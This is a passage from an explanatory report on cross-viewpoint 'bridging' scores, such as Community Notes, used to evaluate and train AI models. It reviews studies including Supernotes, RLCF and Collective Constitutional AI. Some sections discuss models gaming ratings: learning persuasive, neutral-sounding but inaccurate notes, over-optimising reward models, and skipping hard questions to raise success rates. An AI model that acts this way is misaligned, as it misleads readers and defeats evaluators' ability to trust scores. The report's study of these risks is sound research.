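An earlier experiment tested whether a computer could predict which AI-written note would win over both sides before any person had rated it. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, started from posts with several proposed notes, none of which had reached Helpful. They suspected that many of these notes failed because they were one-sided or contained only part of the relevant information. Their method had four steps:

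1. GPT-4o-mini combined different selections of a post's existing notes into 100 candidate notes.
2. Automatic checks removed candidates that were argumentative, expressed opinions, exceeded 280 characters (not counting links) or contained new or broken links.
3. A neural network predicted how a random sample of real contributors would rate each remaining candidate. The researchers had trained and tested it on 2.1 million past ratings, and it used each contributor's estimated leniency and viewpoint.
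4. The Community Notes algorithm turned the predicted ratings into a score, and the candidate with the highest score became the Supernote.

In a test on existing notes, this simulated jury picked the note with the highest real score 70% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing would.

The researchers then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and showed each 12 posts from a set of 100. Each post came with its Supernote and its best existing note, and participants didn't know which was which. They gave the Supernotes an average rating of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the existing notes, and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time.

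Participants also rated ten existing notes that had strongly divided Community Notes contributors. The researchers used these ratings to estimate each participant's viewpoint, which let them apply the Community Notes algorithm to people with no rating history. The Supernotes scored 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24. Anyone evaluating AI answers could use the same technique to place new raters on an established axis of disagreement.

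The choice of posts favoured the Supernotes. The researchers included a post only if the simulated jury scored its Supernote above the best existing note and above 0.40. With real raters, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, below that threshold. This may be because the highest of 100 predictions is likely to be an overestimate, or because each note had only about five raters, which may have lowered its score. The simulated jurors also all came from the same network, so they could share its mistakes.

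A follow-up with 20 participants and 40 posts tested how much the jury contributed. Participants compared each Supernote with a randomly chosen candidate for the same post, and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The jury's choice improved the notes, but Supernotes beat the random candidates by a smaller margin than they had beaten the best existing notes, so much of the gain may have come from having an AI model combine the notes.

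### What a note can tell us about an AI answer

AI systems can write short, sourced corrections that raters on both sides accept about as readily as those written by people. This is useful evidence because the raters were ordinary, unpaid contributors judging real posts.

But an AI note writer can skip any post. The longest of X's lists contained 682,889 posts over four weeks in June 2026. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them (about 1.3%), and a note appeared on 946 of those. The Community Writer also checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. Its success therefore depends partly on predicting what raters will approve, and a chatbot can't be this selective about which questions it answers.

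Success rates don't count the useful notes that an AI writer misses by skipping posts. Li and Bakker found that of the posts their writer judged not to need a note, 39% got a human note, and 8% got one that appeared in public. Of the posts it skipped because it found too little evidence, 12% got a human note that appeared in public. A test of AI answers should count a refusal as a result, since otherwise a model could raise its average by avoiding hard questions.

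Opponents can check a note against its source, so the results also provide little evidence about longer answers to questions of value, such as whether to ban handguns. PARETO is better evidence for those, although its participants judged answers in a survey.

Contributors also choose which notes to rate, and they know when AI wrote one. In the study of collaborative notes, about 5% of written suggestions opposed using AI at all. Such attitudes could make AI notes score lower than the same text would without the label. An evaluator can avoid both problems, along with the effects of timing, by hiding who wrote each answer and having the same raters judge every model's answer to the same prompt.

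## Can cross-viewpoint agreement train a model or set its rules?

Developers can use cross-viewpoint agreement to change a model as well as to test it. They could reward the model for text that raters with opposing views both approve of. Or they could ask the public to propose rules for the model's behaviour and keep only the rules that opposing groups support. The reward affects every sentence the model writes, whereas developers filter the rules only once and end up with a short list that anyone can read.

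### Writing a statement that a divided group will accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment from the AI company DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model then drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, and participants rated their agreement with each one on a seven-point scale.

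The finished system worked in three steps:

1. The language model read the question and the group's opinions, and drafted 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, using only that person's written opinion. The researchers had trained it on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently.
3. A welfare function combined the individual predictions into one score, and the system showed the group the candidate with the highest score.

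The welfare functions are p-means, the family that Blair and colleagues derived for bridging, with each person treated as a separate side. They range from the ordinary average to the minimum. The geometric mean lies between these two and ranks candidates in the same order as the product.

Suppose the predictions for five people are 0.90 for four and 0.20 for the fifth on one candidate, and 0.70 for four and 0.60 for the fifth on another. The first candidate has the higher average (0.76 against 0.68), but the second has the higher minimum (0.60 against 0.20) and a slightly higher geometric mean (0.68 against 0.67).

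Participants preferred the system's statements to those of the same model without fine-tuning more than 70% of the time. They preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another group member 65% of the time, although nobody had written those opinions to win agreement. Group members started on different sides of the question in about half of the rounds, and in 41% of those, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

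However, the experiment doesn't show that a bridging score works better than an average. The main system used the average, and when Bakker and colleagues tried the minimum and the product instead, they found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. Choosing a candidate by predicted agreement also had a smaller estimated effect in their regression (0.12) than the earlier fine-tuning on statements that people had rated as high quality (0.40).

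The system's statements did reflect the opinions of the particular people in the group. When the system silently left out someone's opinion, that person agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions it had used. The omission hardly changed their ratings of the statement's quality.

Bakker and colleagues warn that they didn't train the system to be accurate, so its statements could contain false claims. They also didn't use agreement ratings to pick the examples for fine-tuning, because they wanted the drafts to cover a range of positions. They therefore used predicted agreement mainly to choose between finished drafts, which gave the writing model little chance to learn to exploit the predictor.

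### Training on ratings from opposed raters

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using the score as the reward in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model would predict how raters with various viewpoints would rate a draft note. The matrix factorisation would turn those predictions into an expected item intercept, and training would adjust the writing model to raise that intercept. Supernotes used a similar simulated jury, but only to pick the best of 100 drafts.

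Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes, warn that a model that maximises helpfulness ratings may learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that aren't accurate. It could also assemble impressive-looking evidence for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder for raters to spot. They expect that maximising the predicted score alone would lead to a "safe, bland optimum", with every note in the same inoffensive style. They suggest also rewarding notes for new kinds of framing or research. This would encourage variety, but the new kinds of notes could be just as inaccurate.

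They also worry that AI writers will produce more notes than people can rate, and that human writers will lose interest. Only people would rate notes under their proposal, so raters' time would limit the whole system. R Street counted 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed, compared with 908 for every human one. Even at that lower rate, raters could be overloaded if the number of notes keeps growing.

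The closest thing to a test is CN Grok, a version of X's Grok model trained further on Community Notes data. It is one of two models that draft notes for the Community Writer, the AI note writer run by the Community Notes team. Miller and colleagues say the training used information about what people had previously found helpful, but they don't say whether the reward was a predicted intercept, so it isn't clear that this was RLCF as Li and colleagues proposed it.

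In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes that reached Helpful while using only 22% of all ratings. Among notes with enough ratings to judge, it also had a higher success rate than other AI writers (p = 0.037).

These figures can't isolate the effect of training, because the Community Writer also chooses promising posts, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that start badly. X's records may already contain a fairer comparison, because on a random 10% of posts the system could submit a note from the ordinary Grok 4.20 alongside CN Grok's. Miller and colleagues don't report how those pairs did, and the two models also had different prompts. They also didn't measure whether the notes were accurate, which is what one would most want to know about a model trained to be found helpful.

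X is also trying a faster kind of feedback with collaborative notes, which Grok revises in response to contributors' suggestions. Keith Coleman of X described this as "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De and colleagues found that the contributors who give this feedback had more polarised rating histories than people who rated other notes, and had given more ratings, an average of 936 compared with 252. Revisions that used suggestions from strongly partisan contributors tended to improve a note's score less. A developer who trained a model on these suggestions would need to check who made them, even if a balanced crowd rated the final notes.

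### Choosing a model's rules by agreement

The other use starts from constitutional AI, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model uses it to choose the better of two answers, and the developers train the AI model on those choices. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for its Claude models, so the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what would happen if the public wrote one.

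For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people with some familiarity with generative AI, because others had submitted off-topic statements in pilots. Participants used Polis to vote on proposed rules and add their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

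Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by the Polis product, which multiplies the two groups' estimated approval rates, and kept those scoring above about 0.723. A statement could just reach that score with 85% approval in both groups. Even with 100% approval in one group, it needed about 72% in the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal analysis, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A majority of participants did favour each chosen principle, but the filter was stricter than a majority vote. It still couldn't protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

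The researchers set the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95, rather than relying on a theory of how much agreement is enough. The median statement scored 0.70, so the cut-off fell only slightly above the middle of the list. Most proposals were popular with both groups, and a simple average might have chosen many of the same ones.

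The filter mattered more for disputed values. One proposed rule put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across the groups to enter the constitution. The model still has to answer questions where these values conflict, and its answers then depend on its other rules and on its earlier training, which the participants didn't choose.

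*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own report on the experiment, estimates that the public constitution shared about half of its concepts and values with the one its staff wrote. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, and one of the largest reductions was for disability. It also tended to reframe contentious topics positively rather than refuse to answer.

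The public constitution did not make the model's answers politically balanced. In a test based on opinion surveys, both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, by small but statistically significant margins. The two Polis groups were based on votes about AI and didn't necessarily match political camps, so agreement between them did not guarantee political balance.

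People can also agree on a rule and disagree about what it requires. One of the public's principles is that the model should be balanced and objective and cover every side of an issue. Liberals and conservatives could both vote for that and then object to the same answer about abortion. Anthropic acknowledges that it needed better tests of how faithfully models follow their constitutions. It also used the same training prompts for both models and now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Another useful test would be to show the finished model's answers to people from each opinion group and ask whether they approve.

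OpenAI paid for similar work through its 2023 Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). One project was Aligned, a platform by Ethan Shaotran and colleagues on which participants proposed and rated guidelines for AI models. It selected guidelines with an algorithm inspired by Community Notes. In their 2023 report, Shaotran and colleagues describe initial tests in which 680 participants produced 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. Bridging depends on the lowest support from any one side, which an overall figure doesn't show. The tests also produced a list of guidelines, not a trained model, so they provide no evidence about how a model trained on those guidelines would behave.

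Both projects captured opinion at one moment. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, lists difficulties that OpenAI's programme revealed, including frequent shifts in public opinion, biased selection of participants and the problem of combining views on polarising issues. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a process for continually developing a constitution to address the shifts in opinion.

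A deeper criticism is that the public may have little power even if the voting works well. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded felt the company wasn't very interested in their results. It also questions the programme's assumption that people's values need to converge.

### Keeping the disagreement instead

If people have good reasons to want different things, a developer might do better to preserve their disagreement. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Procaccia also worked on the theory of bridging with Blair and colleagues, so the two approaches don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

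Their method replaces the usual single reward model with several, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the reward models that rank one answer higher have a combined weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is

average of (share of reward models − share of people)²

taken over many pairs of answers. Return to the gun control example, and suppose that all 70 raters on side A prefer answer X and all 30 on side B prefer answer Y. One reward model has to rank either X or Y higher. If it picks X, the error for this pair is (1 − 0.70)², or 0.09. Ten equally weighted reward models, seven of which rank X higher, have no error.

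Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, so they build an approximate set in steps. They train one reward model, measure where its rankings differ from the observed votes, train the next to correct those differences, and then adjust the weights.

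The tests used four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. Sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single model that must pick a winner for each pair. This is a weak comparison, because such a model can't express a 70/30 split. But the tests do show that a few reward models are enough to represent a useful amount of disagreement.

The method can be used without knowing who gave which rating, which makes it easier to apply than matrix factorisation. But it requires several people to judge each pair, and many training datasets keep only the majority's choice. Without rater identities, it also can't find cross-viewpoint agreement. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The totals don't show whether the people who prefer A are the same people who prefer C, so they can't be used to identify which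 annotators usually disagree.

Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate AI model on each reward model. The system could then show several answers or merge them, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the gun control example, random choice would give X to 70% of users and Y to 30%. Average approval would be about 0.82 on side A and 0.32 on side B, compared with 0.62 and 0.60 if everyone received Y. If users could choose, approval would be 0.90 on side A and 0.60 on side B, but the two sides would read different answers.

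Bridging therefore suits texts that many people have to share, such as a note under a public post, a rule for every user or an official summary of a dispute. Preserving disagreement makes sense when people can have different answers without harming each other. For example, one user can have short replies and another long ones, and a story generator should produce more than one kind of story. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise calibration may not suit highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or even a refusal is often safer.

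Neither aim works for settling facts. If 30% of annotators believe a false claim, a calibrated set of models would repeat it in proportion, while a bridging score might favour an answer that avoids the subject.

### Why training on the score is riskier than measuring with it

A score that works well for judging existing text can still be a bad target for training a model to write new text. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), whom Miller and colleagues cite, found that 97% of the Community Notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but their study predates the AI note writers. People who take the trouble to find good sources may also tend to write clearly and calmly, so tone can be a clue to accuracy. A model trained on ratings can learn the tone without doing the research, and a high score would then be much weaker evidence that a note is right.

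The highest of several predicted scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of answers tried. If a reward model's predictions for equally good drafts have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of 16 predictions will be about 0.18 too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 0.32 too high. Training can explore far more text than that, and it also makes the model being trained produce more of whatever the reward model overrates. This is a reason to prefer choosing between a few drafts, as Bakker and colleagues did, when that works well enough.

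New human ratings can reveal this kind of error. Supernotes, for example, scored lower with real raters than the simulated jury had predicted. But new ratings won't help if real raters on both sides also like the misleading text. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI model criticize a note and another defend it, so that raters see possible flaws before they vote. That could make ratings a better guide to accuracy, although the debating models may also make mistakes.

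An ordinary evaluation has less of this problem because the answers exist before anyone rates them. A flaw in the score affects the verdict on those answers but doesn't create more answers with the same flaw. This protection disappears if the developer keeps revising the model until it passes, because that is a slower form of optimisation.

Using agreement to filter rules is safer than using it to reward text, for a similar reason. People can read and debate 95 ideas, but they can't read everything a reward will encourage. The risk returns if an AI model drafts the rules and searches for the wording that wins the most votes.

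Anyone who trains a model on cross-viewpoint agreement should reserve some raters and prompts for testing only. They should also have people check a sample of the answers against evidence, without seeing the approval scores. If approval rises on both sides during training while accuracy falls, the model is learning to produce answers that please raters but inform them less, and training should stop.

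## Does the score measure quality or the leaning of the average rater?

The worked examples of matrix factorisation placed the raters at 0.71 and −0.71, so the neutral point was exactly halfway between the two sides. The real algorithm has to place the neutral point somewhere, but the ratings don't determine where. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves this and calculates that the algorithm places it at a fraction of the average rater's leaning. If most raters lean one way, items that lean the same way score higher than their quality warrants, though by less than they would under a plain average.

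### Two explanations for the same ratings

Gamba and colleagues assume that people really do rate according to the formula the algorithm fits. This is the most favourable case, so a failure here can't be due to a poor fit. Without the terms for lenient and strict raters, the formula is

rating = item's quality + rater's leaning × item's leaning

In this model, a rater with a leaning of zero judges every item by its quality alone, so "quality" means the verdict of a neutral rater.

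In their example, item A has a quality of 0.8 and leans left (−1), while item B has a quality of 0.6 and leans right (1). The three raters stand at −0.5, 0 and 2. The rater at 2 gives A a rating of 0.8 + 2 × (−1) = −1.20 and B a rating of 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 2.60. (Ratings in this example can go below 0 and above 1.)

| Rater's leaning | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rater's leaning if neutral is at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
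| −0.5 | 1.30 | 0.10 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.20 | 2.60 | 1 |

Now suppose the true neutral point is at 1. Every rater's leaning falls by 1, as in the last column. To keep the ratings the same, we add each item's leaning to its quality, which gives a quality of −0.2 for A and 1.6 for B. The last rater, now at 1, still gives A a rating of −0.2 + 1 × (−1) = −1.20. The other five ratings also stay the same, but B is now much better than A.

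Someone who sees only the six ratings can't tell which version is right. A is better if neutral lies below 0.10 on the original scale, and B is better if it lies above.

The same can happen with any two items whose leanings differ, because some choice of neutral point reverses their order. A method that uses only the ratings must give the same answer in both versions, so it gets one of them wrong. Collecting more ratings or writing a cleverer algorithm doesn't help. Other changes to the hidden numbers also leave every rating the same, such as stretching the raters' scale and shrinking the items' scale to match, but Gamba and colleagues show that only moving the raters' neutral point affects the ranking.

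The proof allows neutral to be anywhere, even beyond the most extreme rater. It is reasonable to assume that neutral lies somewhere among the raters, but that assumption doesn't come from the ratings, and it may not be enough to settle which item ranks higher. In the example, the raters range from −0.5 to 2, and the order flips when neutral is at 0.10, well within that range. The ambiguity matters much less for items that barely lean. If A and B had leanings of −0.05 and 0.05, neutral would have to move by more than 2 to reverse their order.

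### Where the algorithm puts neutral

Several sets of hidden numbers can fit the ratings equally well. Matrix factorisation still produces a single ranking because regularisation penalises large numbers, so the algorithm selects the set with the smallest total penalty. That selection determines which viewpoint the algorithm treats as neutral.

Two parts of the penalty pull the anchor in different directions. The sum of the raters' squared leanings is smallest when we measure leanings from the pool's average, so the penalty on leanings pulls the anchor towards that average, which is 0.5 in the example. The penalty on quality pulls it back, because moving the anchor adds a multiple of each item's leaning to its quality, which makes the qualities larger overall if quality and leaning are unrelated. With equal penalties, Gamba and colleagues' formula puts the anchor at about 0.26. The estimated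 qualities are then 0.54 for A and 0.86 for B, so the algorithm ranks B higher even though it is the worse item.

In general, the anchor is s times the pool's mean leaning, where s is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the penalty on quality grows relative to the penalty on the raters' leanings. The plain average of an item's ratings is the item's quality plus the item's leaning times the pool's mean leaning, which corresponds to s = 1. So matrix factorisation keeps a fraction s of the plain average's bias.

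To see how much that might be, put 70 raters at −1 and 30 at 1, which gives a mean of −0.40. They rate 100 items, half leaning each way by 1. Take two items of identical quality, one leaning towards each side. According to the formula, the item that leans towards the larger side gets this much of an advantage:

| Scoring method | Undeserved advantage |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 |
| Matrix factorisation, equal penalties | 0.41 |
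| Matrix factorisation, penalty on quality five times as heavy | 0.14 |

Community Notes uses the five-to-one ratio, which seems to keep its anchor closer to neutral. But the formula assumes that everyone rates everything and that the penalties are very light, so the last row only roughly describes the real system.

Choosing the penalties therefore also means choosing how much the majority's viewpoint counts. Gamba and colleagues describe this as a normative choice that looks like routine tuning. If the penalty on quality is very light, the ranking approaches the one that best satisfies the average rater. That could be a reasonable aim if the raters resemble the people who will read the items, but it differs from finding the best item.

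### When a balanced pool is enough

The algorithm is guaranteed to rank every set of items correctly only if the raters' mean leaning is zero. This assumes that the ratings follow the formula, the items' leanings average zero, an item's quality is unrelated to its leaning, and raters on one side are no more lenient than those on the other. Even with a skewed pool, the algorithm reverses two items only if their difference in quality is smaller than the anchor times their difference in leaning.

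The assumption that a note's quality is unrelated to its leaning is probably the least realistic. Suppose that on some topic, left-leaning notes are better sourced than right-leaning ones. The algorithm will then attribute part of that difference to viewpoint and score the left-leaning notes too low, even if its raters are perfectly balanced. A heavier penalty on quality makes this worse, so the five-to-one ratio reduces another bias at the risk of increasing this one.

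A balanced pool is also different from a representative one. If 60% of a country leans one way, so will a representative sample, and the sample's mean leaning won't be zero. The Community Notes pool may be neither balanced nor representative. *Trust the crowd* cites research showing that people who fact-check on X tend to be heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides. That makes them unusual, but it doesn't show which way they lean on average. Gamba and colleagues think a skew is likely because contributors choose to join.

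They compare their result to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Under the theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Individual jurors' mistakes cancel out only because the jurors have no shared tendency towards the wrong verdict. Similarly, raters' leanings cancel out in matrix factorisation only if they average zero. Recruiting more people from a skewed pool makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

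### What happened in simulations

Nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the true leanings of real raters, so Gamba and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data. In each run, 101 simulated raters judged 100 items with random qualities and leanings, and the algorithm applied equal penalties. The researchers varied the raters' mean leaning from −2 to 2, with ten runs at each value. As predicted, the anchor followed the mean. The anchor was about half the mean when the pool leaned slightly to one side, and between 0.72 and 0.78 when the mean was 2, where the predicted value was 0.80. The results were similar when raters could only answer yes or no.

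A test compared the total quality of the ten items the algorithm ranked highest with that of the ten best items. The algorithm's choices had 0.7% less total quality when the pool of raters was balanced, and 21% less when the raters' mean leaning was 2 in either direction. That skew is extreme, since it would put about 98% of the raters on one side of neutral. The loss was smaller for milder skews.

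They then generated ratings in three ways that break the formula, and fitted the same algorithm to each.

| How raters respond to an item's leaning | Quality lost, balanced pool | Quality lost, mean leaning of 2 either way |
|---|---|---|
| As the formula assumes | 0.7% | 21.1% |
| They prefer items close to their own position | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Strong leanings on both sides add an extra boost | 12.3% | 50.4% |
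| They also disagree about something unrelated | 0.5% | 44.2% |

Recovery failed in the middle two cases, even when the pool was balanced, because raters preferred items near their own position. A rater at position u lowers the rating of an item at position v by (u − v)², which equals u² − 2uv + v². The algorithm can treat u² as the rater's strictness and 2uv as shared viewpoint. But v² depends only on the item, so the algorithm subtracts it from the item's quality. An excellent item therefore scores badly if its leaning puts it far from the centre.

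The extra boost has the opposite effect. It adds 0.3 × u²v², which is never negative, to the rating, so strongly leaning items look better than they are. Squares are the same on both sides of neutral, so balancing the pool doesn't remove either error.

Gamba and colleagues acknowledge that these checks were preliminary, but models of voting commonly assume that people prefer positions close to their own. If raters of AI answers have the same preference, the item intercept will partly reward moderation. That might be welcome in an answer about abortion, but the score would no longer be a measure of quality.

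Real raters also differ in how strongly they respond to quality. The formula assumes that they all respond equally, and the simulations did not cover this difference. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's ratings into two random halves and estimated from each half how closely the ratings tracked quality. Among people with at least 500 ratings, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.89, so the differences between raters are consistent.

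Missing ratings may matter more than any of this. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also tested the algorithm on simulated notes of known quality. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In larger simulations, with 20,000 notes and raters who favoured some notes over others when choosing what to rate, it consistently withheld more than 40%. Random assignment, as in PARETO, prevents raters from choosing what they rate, but some ratings are still missing.

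### Ways to fix the neutral point

Since ratings can't reveal the neutral point, the missing information has to come from somewhere else.

Experts can set the neutral point by judging some of the items. If an expert rates A 0.2 above B in the example, only a neutral point of zero matches that difference. Real ratings are noisy, so an evaluator would need many such items, with leanings in both directions. The experts' viewpoint then defines what counts as neutral. This works well for judging whether a note describes a vaccine trial correctly, but there is no equivalent expert on whether to tax the wealthy more.

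Independent markers of quality, such as whether an answer cites a source, can also help because they don't change when the neutral point moves. The evaluator shouldn't ask the raters to assess the sources, however, because their views on sources can be partisan too. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) compared Birdwatch raters' opinions of sources with journalists' scores for the same websites. Of 656 notes, 238 cited sources that journalists scored well but most raters considered poor. One note used Politifact and AP News to confirm that Joe Biden was president, and 12 of its 14 raters called those sources unreliable.

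*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* reports that good sourcing and good ratings go together on average. But a model rewarded for citations can learn to add irrelevant ones, so someone has to check that the source supports the claim.

A third option is to require high approval from both sides, which is the basic idea of bridging. Under the formula, an item gets high ratings from raters on both sides of neutral only if its quality is high and its leaning is small, so the choice of anchor hardly affects it. If the pass mark in the example is 0.50, A fails with the rater at 2, and B fails with the rater at −0.5. The rule avoids choosing the worse item by rejecting both, including A, which the neutral rater would have passed.

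This option works only if the evaluator knows who is on which side. Community Notes divides raters by whether their estimated factor is above or below zero, and that zero is the anchor. If neutral moves to 1 in the example, the rater who was in the middle is counted as being on the left. Sides inferred from ratings can therefore have the same bias as the score they are supposed to check.

### What equal weighting does for AI evaluation

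An evaluator can avoid that circularity by asking raters for their position on the issue, as Stray and colleagues did. The evaluator can then average each side's ratings separately and give each average half the weight. In the pool of 70 raters at −1 and 30 at 1, the two leanings cancel, and the undeserved advantage of 0.80 drops to zero. It stays at zero even if the evaluator recruits 90 people from one side and ten from the other, although an average of only ten ratings is noisy.

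Equal weighting corrects for how many raters each side has, but not for how far each side is from neutral. If the raters at −0.5 and 2 are the two sides in the example, their midpoint is 0.75, which is further from neutral than the original pool's average of 0.5. A then averages 0.05 and B averages 1.35, so B scores much higher even though it is the worse item.

The two sides also need to use the rating scale in the same way. If people on one side rate everything 0.10 lower, an answer that both like equally will look slanted. In the PARETO results, the two sides gave nearly the same average score to arguments for their own position, and nearly the same to arguments for the opposing one. This would be unlikely if one side were much harsher or much further from neutral, unless GPT also wrote more extreme arguments for one side. Equal weighting also assumes that the participants are typical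 of their side, which is uncertain for people who take online surveys.

When raters disagree about values, the evaluator may want to anchor the score at the halfway point between the two sides, and choosing that anchor openly lets critics argue with the decision. But there is no reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between the two sides in a dispute over facts.

### Are the published notes accurate?

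Comparisons with experts can show whether cross-viewpoint agreement selects accurate text. The most favourable result comes from the COVID-19 vaccine study by Matthew Allen and colleagues. Of 45,783 notes from the year after December 2022, 657 were about COVID-19 vaccination. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist checked a random sample of 205 (CIDRAP, *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*). They judged 97.5% entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Before discussing their differences, they agreed on accuracy 96% of the time. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, while 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs or tabloids.

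Based on these 205 notes, the true share that are entirely accurate is probably between 94% and 99%. But these were easy cases. Nimit Desai, one of the researchers, said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", according to Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*. More than a third were about conspiracy theories. The accuracy figure also doesn't measure how much the rating rule contributed, since careful writers might produce accurate notes under any rule.

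A stricter test gave a worse result. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 634 health notes that had reached Helpful status and asked GPT-4.1 whether the evidence each note cited was relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented it faithfully. Only 75% passed both checks. About 11% failed on relevance, and another 14% misrepresented their source. In one example, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The note cited a general article on heart disease from the association that didn't mention vaccines.

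These findings are compatible with the vaccine study, because a note can be true even if its link doesn't support it. Wu and colleagues measured whether notes were faithful to their sources, while Allen and colleagues measured whether notes were true. The 75% figure depends on the judgement of a language model, GPT-4.1. Two human experts examined the 89 notes that had misrepresented their sources and agreed on what had gone wrong in each, but their check doesn't show how many bad notes the model missed. Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the writing style.

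The crowd's ratings did carry some information. In the same dataset, 75% of the notes rated Helpful passed both checks, compared with 44% of the 634 notes rated Not Helpful.

Saeed and colleagues compared Birdwatch with professional fact-checkers on a wider range of topics. They used data from 2021, before the switch to bridging, so their results concern the contributors and not the algorithm. Paid workers helped them match 2,208 tweets to existing fact-checks of similar claims. The table covers the 1,793 tweets for which the professionals reached a clear verdict.

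| Professionals' verdict on the claim | Most notes called the tweet misleading | Most notes called it not misleading | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible (1,593 tweets) | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible (200 tweets) | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The contributors agreed with the professionals on 83% of these tweets, but calling every tweet misleading would have produced 89% agreement. They labeled 85% of the tweets with credible claims as misleading. Many of these may not be mistakes, because a tweet can contain several claims and the fact-check may have covered a different one. In others, contributors took a joke seriously or seemed to be biased. High agreement on a collection of mostly false claims is therefore weak evidence that a crowd can tell true from false. Someone testing raters of AI answers should include plenty of correct answers.

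The crowd's verdicts were also not fully independent of the professionals'. A Birdwatch note came before the matching fact-check for only 129 of the 2,208 tweets, and Politifact was among the most-cited sources. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) likewise reports that crowds often rely on existing professional analyses. This reliance may explain some of the agreement in other comparisons, such as one described in *Readable and neutral?*, where Community Notes and replies based on professional fact-checks largely agreed about the tweets they both covered. A crowd that can look up the answer may do much worse on claims that nobody has checked, and many AI answers contain such claims.

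More recent data include posts that are true. *Fact-check?* (2026) looked at 19,042 posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify, and used Grok's verdicts as the standard. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Most of this fourfold difference came from contributors' choice of which posts to write notes on, before anyone rated them. They wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the inaccurate posts and 10.0% of the accurate ones. The ratings added a smaller difference. Among posts with a critical note, X displayed one on 27.5% of the inaccurate posts and 15.5% of the accurate ones.

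Grok is not an expert, so some of the disagreements may be its mistakes. Others aren't really disagreements, because 37.4% of the notes displayed on "accurate" posts added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim.

An overall accuracy figure can't show whether the remaining errors favour one side, as they would if the anchor were misplaced. To test for that, experts would need to judge the accuracy of several hundred notes, some leaning left and some leaning right. If left-leaning notes got higher intercepts than equally accurate right-leaning ones, the anchor would be too far to the left. X already publishes the ratings needed for this test, and an evaluator could run the same check on AI answers to factual questions.

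## What kind of disagreement among raters does the method need?

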